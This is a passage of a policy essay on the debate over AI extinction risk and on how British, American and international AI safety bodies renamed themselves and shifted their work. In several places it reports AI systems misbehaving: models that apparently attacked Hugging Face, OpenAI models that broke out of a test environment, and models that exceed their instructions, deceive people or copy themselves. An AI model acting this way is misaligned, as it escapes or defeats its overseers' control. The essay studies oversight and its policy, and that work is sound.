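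These are good objections to the leading arguments, but a gap in an argument for a risk doesn't show the risk is small. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action and still do something else. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that capable models sometimes take drastic steps on their own, but it doesn't fill the gap Thorstad found, because the models didn't try to take power from humanity.

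Thorstad wants an argument for existential risk as strong as the interest governments have taken in it. Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the risk aside. Their positions are easier to reconcile if the strength of the argument needed depends on the policy it is meant to justify. A law that stops companies from training larger models needs a strong case, since it would be an expensive mistake if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A government needs a much weaker case to pay ten researchers to find out whether models resist being switched off.

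### Does the talk distract from present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made similar complaints. Richards and colleagues explain how talk of extinction might distract from present risks. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing.

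They also point out that some remedies for one risk can worsen others. A rule against publishing powerful models might make it harder for a dangerous one to spread, but it could also keep outsiders from inspecting the models and help a few companies dominate the market. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same conflict and doubt that governments can solve it by compromise.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had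 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

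| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The fall of 0.42 is consistent with the distraction objection, but it narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and disappeared in the larger experiment the following month. The results therefore give little support to the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs.

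The experiments don't show what happens to a government's budget. A participant can rate every harm at nine out of ten, but a minister who gives £10 million to one programme can't spend that money on another. The experiments also measured opinions after a handful of headlines, whereas officials have heard the debate for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the study leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

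Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that talk of extinction has not completely distracted politicians from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses when many people were talking about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. However, a government can pass laws on present harms and still underfund the people who enforce them.

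A small safety body has to make some trade-offs. A researcher who spends a month testing whether a model can copy itself can't spend that month on gender bias, and one who writes a data-quality guide has less time for work on loss of control. Limited time is a reason to compare the two projects, but it isn't a reason to favor either one.

### Do AI companies gain from the warnings?

The *Nature* editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies. If a product might destroy the world, investors may conclude that it is powerful enough to make them rich. Politicians may ask its developers for advice, and the developers can steer the discussion towards future dangers and away from the harm their products do now.

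Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that AI companies promote talk of extinction to attract investment or avoid regulation. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy companies generally played down the dangers of their products. Frightening the public would also be risky for a company that wanted to avoid regulation.

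The simple form of the advertising theory became harder to believe in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and share prices slipped the following Monday at the prospect of a smaller AI building programme, ABC News reported. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If he is right that regulation would do so, the warnings are bad advertising.

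It is still reasonable to suspect that companies support some regulations out of self-interest. A large company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and restrictions on open models would protect companies that keep their models private. We should look closely at the regulations these companies propose, but their possible gain isn't evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control.

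Anyone who judges the argument by its supporters' interests should also consider the sceptics' interests. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Meta donates to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its publications. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong either.

### Does the worry come from a narrow movement?

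Effective altruism and longtermism, movements that some NIST staff reportedly distrusted, did much to bring extinction risk to governments' attention. They also had money; Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. Price recounts that in 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about extinction risk sounded "closer to a religion than research".

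This objection has some merit, because people who share funders, employers and friends can come to share assumptions without noticing, and may not hear from anyone who would challenge them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy people in the North have made their own fears the world's priority, while disinformation is already doing damage in countries such as Kenya.

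But the worry has spread well beyond the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, share it, as does Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. They could be wrong, but they aren't a fringe group.

The argument doesn't depend on longtermism either. Longtermists think extinction is especially bad because it would prevent huge numbers of future people from living. Someone who gives no weight to those future people can still object to the deaths of eight billion living ones. Thorstad writes that doubts about AI risk weaken the practical case for longtermism, because many longtermists name AI as the greatest existential risk of this century.

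Price suggests that an organisation facing an unfamiliar danger should ignore attacks on the character of the people who warn of it, unless the attacks bear on whether their advice is reliable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and managers overruled them. Those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas people who warn of extinction are describing machines that don't exist yet. Even so, the case shows how an organisation can dismiss a warning out of contempt for the people giving it instead of examining what they say.

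### What officials said in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post received 175 million views, and ministers had to respond. Ahmed (2026) put the claim to Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, at the Labour Party's annual conference in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

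Narayan said that when people in the laboratories are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He called testing good but "clearly insufficient", and said countries had to build up their defences. He was most concerned about cyberattacks, then biological and chemical risks, and about models that go beyond what people ask of them. But he said the "logical loops" needed to turn these risks into an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

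This is a respectable objection to the argument. Narayan accepted that models sometimes exceed their instructions, but doubted the steps from there to human extinction. Thorstad's paper sets out the same doubt in detail. Narayan didn't use it as a reason to do nothing, since the defences he wanted would help against a disobedient AI as well as a human hacker.

President Trump, by contrast, responded on 14 September that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and likened it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. Somewhat inconsistently, he also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

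In his posts, Trump attacks the people giving the warnings but doesn't address their reasons. His worry about China raises a real question about the downsides of slowing down, but the size of those downsides doesn't affect whether AI could escape control.

### Is the stigma among the public, experts or officials?

The American public doesn't seem to find the subject ridiculous. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while 11% were not concerned at all. The poll came soon after a burst of alarming news, so some of this concern may fade. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported another poll in which about eight in ten adults thought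 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

People can be concerned about something without thinking about it much. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had likewise concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) that warnings of extinction hadn't led to lasting public action, and that people worried more about AI when they heard about jobs or mental health. A politician who ignored extinction in early 2026 would probably have lost few votes.

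The public also shares some of the safety bodies' priorities. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. That gives governments a reason to work on misuse, but a third of the public is a large group to ignore.

Experts are more divided, and some are openly scornful. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent compared a forecast of rapid progress to the "bullshit thinking" of an earlier futurist. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. Even Emma Hoes, whose experiments undermined the distraction objection, referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls that phrase "totally inappropriate".

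Scorn for extinction scenarios doesn't mean that experts think AI is safe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

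For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. The estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell by eight percentage points, to 9%.

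A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These thresholds are far short of extinction. The sample may also lean towards worried people, because some experts volunteered and each rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues found especially wide disagreement about the worst outcomes.

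When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and concentration of power came second, with 24%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at about 22%. A safety body would miss much of what these experts fear if it worked only on data quality, but not if it worked on misuse.

There is less evidence about officials. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, claims that policymakers were "embarrassed" to be seen endorsing science-fiction fears, yet afraid to dismiss them. But MacCarthy names no such official, and wanted governments to drop the subject. A British House of Lords committee said that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers, although it would not rule out catastrophe. Its members may simply have found the argument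 for extinction risk weak.

Most of these polls and ministerial statements come from 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, but governments set up most of the safety bodies between 2023 and 2025. In June 2024, people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment thought existential risks were less likely than present harms, but about equally serious if they happened. Even then, ordinary people seem to have doubted the danger more than they mocked it. The scorn officials had reason to fear came largely from scientists and journalists, who were also the most likely to read a safety body's reports.

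By late 2026, how freely a safety body could discuss extinction probably depended more on its government than on public ridicule. While the American centre was reporting to Trump's White House, Britain's institute told the prime minister in November that AI could outpace people's ability to control it.

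## How do words such as "safety" and "security" shape what these bodies do?

A body's name does not reliably show whether it studies large or distant dangers. Britain's institute dropped the word "safety" from its name 21 months before it warned the prime minister that AI could outpace human control. Japan's institute kept the word but mostly wrote guides for companies.

Words have mattered more in the documents that set out what a body will do and who can work with it. In Britain and the United States, officials changed the vocabulary and the work at about the same time, and they cut back research on bias more than research on catastrophe. It is often hard to tell whether a new word caused a change in the work or ministers chose it to describe a decision they had already made.

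| Date | Body or event | Old name | New name | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | International summit, Paris | AI Safety Summit (2023) | AI Action Summit | Much broader agenda |
| February 2025 | Britain's institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Dropped bias, added a crime team, kept loss of control |
| June 2025 | American institute | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Kept tests for weapons and cyberattacks, added work on foreign competition |
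| December 2025 | International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Little |
| February 2026 | International summit, New Delhi | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit | More on economic and social development |
| By October 2026 | American centre | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Little in its stated remit |

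### How a buzzword works

A buzzword is a fashionable, approving and loosely defined word that people with different aims can all adopt. The philosopher and historian of science Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent studied science-policy buzzwords such as "responsible innovation" and "green technology" in *The politics of buzzwords at the interface of technoscience, market and society* (2014). Bensaude-Vincent described them as "hollow terms, with more hype than substance" (quoted in *Science, politics and magic*, a 2016 post on the blog Making Science Public). But Bensaude-Vincent also argued that people can use them to draw attention to an issue, set an attractive goal and bring together groups that agree on little else.

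"Responsible innovation" is a good example of a phrase that few people would oppose. Nerlich (2014) observed that research funders, industry and scholars who study science critically all supported it. It already had its own journal. Funders can then make such a phrase a condition of their grants. fpol.no describes grant applications in which researchers must explain how their work engages the public and how it might affect society and the environment. Some people's jobs then depend on the phrase, even if they still disagree about what it means.

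Andrea Cornwall, a scholar of international development, described the same process in foreign aid and called its buzzwords "passwords to funding and influence" (Cornwall, 2007; also the opening chapter of Cornwall and Eade, *Deconstructing Development Discourse*, 2010). Many of these words began as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts", ideas that people support in the abstract but endlessly dispute in practice. Once such a word becomes a password, people have less reason to argue about it, because they can use it in a funding proposal without changing what they do.

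The words around a buzzword also affect what it suggests. In earlier work that GSDRC summarises, Cornwall and Karen Brock found that when people combine words, some meanings become more prominent and others disappear. "Safety" next to "fairness" makes a reader think of biased software, while "security" next to "innovation" is more likely to suggest foreign hackers and economic rivals.

"Safety" was a buzzword in the Bletchley Declaration, which covered both biased software and catastrophe. A government that feared biological weapons and one that cared mainly about deepfakes could each set up a "safety institute" without agreeing on its purpose. This vagueness probably helped the network grow to ten members within about a year. It also let each host agency decide what the word meant.

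"Security" can be just as vague. NIST has funded an "AI Economic Security Center" for manufacturing productivity, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. This work may benefit the country, but it has little to do with stopping cyberattacks.

"Trustworthy" covers even more. NIST's 2023 AI risk framework lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including being reliable, safe, secure, explainable, fair and careful with private data. A body could work on any of these and call its work trustworthy AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy AI", called the idea a marketing story invented by industry. He wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that colleagues had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" from the guidelines. One red line he had helped draft concerned AI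 that people can no longer understand or control. This is one participant's account, but if it is accurate, the group set aside a form of loss of control when it chose friendlier wording.

"Frontier" sounds more technical, and officials can define it exactly. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is a public threshold. In the United States, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a working group that includes the National Security Agency is to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as "frontier". A company can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify, but outsiders won't be able to check whether the benchmark misses a dangerous model.

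### Two arguments about what "safety" should mean

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. By this very broad definition, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the field just as much as a study of AI-assisted terrorism.

Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often use the term differently in practice. The two distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, from the "operative" one, which governs how they apply the word. Researchers often treat AI safety as being about catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, which makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation seem marginal. This affects whose work gets funding and whom politicians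 consult as experts.

Britain's and Japan's institutes both adopted broad definitions of safety, but their publications show that the concepts that guided their work were much narrower and very different from each other. Someone who read only the definitions would expect the institutes to do similar work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project by how well it reduces harm. On this view, a body that works on data poisoning is doing safety work, but it can't exclude extinction just because the subject seems to belong to a different field. The argument is less useful to a director with 30 staff, who has to leave something out. If another part of government already deals with bias, a safety body may be right to leave it alone, even though bias is a safety problem.

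Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, want a stricter definition of "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for borrowing words from safety engineering without keeping their meaning. Their examples include "red-teaming" and "safety case", an engineer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

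In older industries, "safe enough" refers to a limit. Khlaaf and West describe the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people accept. For a country of 70 million, that would be

70 × 100 = 7,000 deaths a year

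Starr considered this an upper bound and wanted designers to aim for far fewer. Experts could estimate the risk, but Starr thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. No such limit exists for AI, and Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have substituted their own. In their view, companies use "existential" risks and an arms race with China to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems sooner.

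Their point about limits applies to national safety bodies too. Britain's institute doesn't certify models as safe, so "safety institute" was arguably a misleading name for it.

Their account of existential risk is less convincing as a general explanation, because some people who warn of extinction want AI development to slow down. Starr's method would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An engineer can estimate the deaths from a reactor of known design, but the harm from a chatbot depends on how each customer uses it, which may range from writing poems to planning air strikes.

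Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that treating AI safety as a branch of engineering will exclude social harms, while Khlaaf and West fear that without engineering standards, "safety" can mean whatever a company wants it to mean. A national body could respond to both concerns by naming the harm it is testing for and the level it considers too high.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said that its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

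Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it matched what the public expected of such an organisation. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

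The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, argued that little had changed because it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that it had invited grant applications on social problems such as biased AI in transport and emergency services. The institute's founding document had also listed biased outputs as a subject for its first evaluations. Kyle was therefore roughly right about the tests for dangerous abilities, which continued, but wrong about the remit as a whole.

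Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its AI institute's work. He said it was unclear who would take over, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Bias in automated systems had already caused scandals in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. The Independent reported that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact also criticised the change.

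Kyle partly answered Birtwistle's question in his letter, saying that other parts of his department would deal with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that funds ways of reducing discrimination. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a funding programme can't easily test leading models before their release, as the institute can. It is hard to say how much research on bias Britain lost, because the institute hasn't published its spending on each risk.

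AI Now had a different worry about the renamed institute, which was working with the defence ministry's science laboratory. When the government announced the new name, it also announced a deal with Anthropic on public services. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but wanted evaluators to be independent of industry and warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could make AI systems look ready for defence work before they were. The institute can't formally approve a system, which limits this danger, but a company or a general could still treat a finished test as approval.

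Some early reports wrongly suggested that Britain had given up on the largest risks. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) likewise concluded that the institute would study only harms with a clear perpetrator. The mistake was understandable, because the announcement concentrated on criminals and hostile states.

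Kyle's letter contradicts it. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's later research agenda still covers loss of control. It also covers manipulation and societal resilience, so the institute didn't abandon social risks altogether. Of the subjects critics feared would be dropped, only bias clearly disappeared.

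The Center for AI Policy explains that in English "safety" usually concerns accidents and faults, as in aviation, while "security" suggests an attacker. A model that escapes its operators fits neatly under "security" only if one thinks of the model itself as the attacker, but the word was vague enough for Kyle to stretch it to cover this case. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both ideas, so the Chinese standards committee could list poisoned data and runaway AI in one framework without choosing between them.

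### The American institute changes its name twice

American officials changed the wording of the institute's agreement with its partners before they renamed the institute. In March 2025, Will Knight of *Wired* reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside organisations. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to offer. It also asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", and linked this to human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

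NIST also removed passages about finding and fixing discrimination, labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. Developing standards for authenticating content had been one of the institute's original tasks. The words came close to being what Cornwall calls passwords, because a specialist in fairness could no longer offer that skill in the terms NIST asked for. Most of the deleted wording that Knight described concerned discrimination and fake content, and the instruction doesn't show that anyone stopped studying loss of control.

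In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in the announcement that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre nonetheless kept its national-security testing. Its remit, now on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

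Some of the centre's tasks were new, however. The Department of Commerce's founding announcement had focused on standards and testing. The centre now also assesses foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These added tasks fit the word "innovation" better than "safety".

The remit mentions backdoors, but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. To an engineer, a backdoor is the same fault whoever planted it, and a dishonest contractor could plant one in an American model. The centre could still look for such a backdoor as part of its general security work, but the remit gives the impression that backdoors are mainly a foreign threat.

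"Demonstrable" may matter more than any word in the centre's title, since it favours risks that a laboratory can already show. Estimating the chance of extinction would be hard to justify under that term. Loss of control is a less clear case, because after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, officials could reasonably argue that they had a demonstrated example of it.

The second change of name came from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces his complaints to July 2025, when he called AI "pure genius". On 29 September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever the law allowed. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.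 The exact date of the centre's renaming is unclear, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October.

The new name hardly changed the centre's mission. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page preserves the earlier mission sentence, and the current version differs only in the centre's name and the change from "AI" to "SI". The centre also continues its testing work under the new terms. NIST has asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift". Testers normally use "uplift" to mean the extra help AI gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon.

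The centre's grander name has not brought it much money either. Its allocation was $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

Trump's order has, however, made it harder to talk about the danger of extinction. People who warn about it often use "superintelligence" in its established sense of AI far more capable than people. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including spam filters.

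The confusion could affect laws and official documents. In the week before Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the definition in Trump's order would apply to spam filters and weather forecasts. South Korea's institute lists superintelligence as a loss-of-control risk, and an American colleague who discussed it in an official document would have to explain which meaning they intended. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), but Giella still described confusion over the term about a week after that deadline.

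Agencies have put effort into the change in wording. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old wording in legal texts and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). At NASA, senior officials pressed staff to make the changes faster, and some employees were concerned (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*).

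The buzzwords that Cornwall and Bensaude-Vincent studied spread because everyone found them agreeable, but the president imposed "Super Intelligence" and called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Industry allies such as Elon Musk adopted the new term, while Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old one. Using the new term has become a sign of loyalty, and readers can learn very little from it about which risks an agency studies.

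### The network and the summits

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego. Two of its most important members, Britain and the United States, had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own bodies, so the old name no longer described them. The new name described the network's mostly technical work more accurately.

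The name change probably made little difference to what members study. Forecasts of human extinction don't fit well under "measurement", but members had avoided them under the old name too.

The summits changed much more. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was called the AI Safety Summit, and the February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, calls this a radical change of focus in what was supposed to be the same series of events. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

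The organisers in Paris made trust in AI one of five themes, alongside subjects such as the future of work. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven. Safety had been the reason for the first summit, but the agenda now also covered economic growth and access to computing power. Ministers had two days for all seven themes, which left less time to discuss catastrophic risks.

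Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security. Britain thus emphasized "security" that week in both its diplomacy and the new name of its institute.

The scientific work continued despite the changes of title. Governments at Bletchley Park had commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and new editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report kept "safety" in its name and still covered loss of control. Kyle relied on it when he explained why an institute for "security" should study dangers from the models themselves.

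### How advocates learned the new vocabulary

People who worry about catastrophic risks have also changed their language. When the American institute became a centre for "standards and innovation", the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and on risks from domestic and foreign models. The group's president, Brad Carson, said innovation and security "must go hand in hand". A year later, President Trump used both words in the title of an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The group's name contains "responsible innovation", one of the phrases that Bensaude-Vincent studied.

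The Center for AI Policy advised against fighting over names. It expected American policymakers to be tempted to copy Britain's new title and did not object, as long as the institute kept studying faults in AI systems as well as misuse. Looking only at misuse, it argued, would be like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It also suggested that "safety" had become a liability in the United States because some people associated the word with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject.

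Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, proposes that advocates keep trying to interest politicians in AI safety but also look for policies that serve goals politicians already have. A minister who wants economic growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered disease. One who cares about national security might support a team that tests new models. Any government has reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power or water supply, and officials who watch for those attacks may also notice early signs of something worse.

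Whittlestone insists that the benefits must be genuine, and warns advocates not to introduce safety policies under false pretences. This is practical as well as moral advice. If a minister pays for model testing only because it helps the economy, the tests with the least economic value will be the easiest to cut, possibly including tests of whether a model resists being switched off.

Whittlestone also suggests preparing policies in advance, because an accident or a startling new AI ability could quickly revive interest. The advice suits loss of control, because work on that risk is hard to present as a way to promote growth. Officials are more likely to act on it after an alarming incident if a plan already exists.

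Britain's institute offers some support for this strategy. Its researchers kept working on loss of control while ministers talked about criminals and hostile states, and the government kept funding this work even though it had grown tired of "safety". The word "security" may have protected the work, or ministers may have valued it enough to keep it under any name.

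## When does a national body take up loss of control?

Britain's AI Security Institute works on loss of control because its founders put the subject on its list in 2023 and later governments kept funding the research. In 2026 the US government had access to the same leading models and had seen many of the same incidents, yet the public part of its work was about hacking. Access to models and alarming incidents are evidently not enough to move a national body beyond near-term risks. Skilled staff, freedom to publish and a head of government who wants to understand the risk may all matter, but Britain was strong on all three in 2026 and the United States weak, so comparing the two countries can't show which of them made the difference.

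### The letter of November 2026

The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared the next day.

*Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If AI systems came to do all of this work, each one could build a more capable successor without human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is essentially the scenario in I. J. Good's 1965 essay. The directors thought it had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global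 action* (2026).

Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, and the conclusion included no probability or mention of extinction.

Their uncertainty is easy to understand, because the conclusion compares two speeds and the institute has a good measure of only one. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, reports Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The growth over a year is

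2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

which comes to about 2.8 times for a doubling time of eight months and 5.3 times for five. If AI could handle a one-hour task in one January, it could handle a task of almost three hours by the next January at the old rate, and one of more than five hours at the new rate.

There is no comparable measure for oversight. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the techniques will fail. A trend in hacking also covers only one of the abilities an AI system might need to escape control, and doesn't measure how often a system would try.

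The directors added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. This is a reasonable argument against waiting for proof, but it also makes the warning hard to check. If nothing dramatic happened for a year, the directors might have been wrong, or the acceleration might have begun inside companies without outsiders noticing. Outsiders could more easily tell which if companies reported how much of their research was done by AI.

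### What Burnham proposed

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He wanted international agreement on four "guardrails", which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
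- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only one item on the list is about human control. Openness and independent checks would help with almost any risk, including data poisoning, and keeping AI from bad actors addresses misuse. A government that found loss of control far-fetched could therefore accept most of the list.

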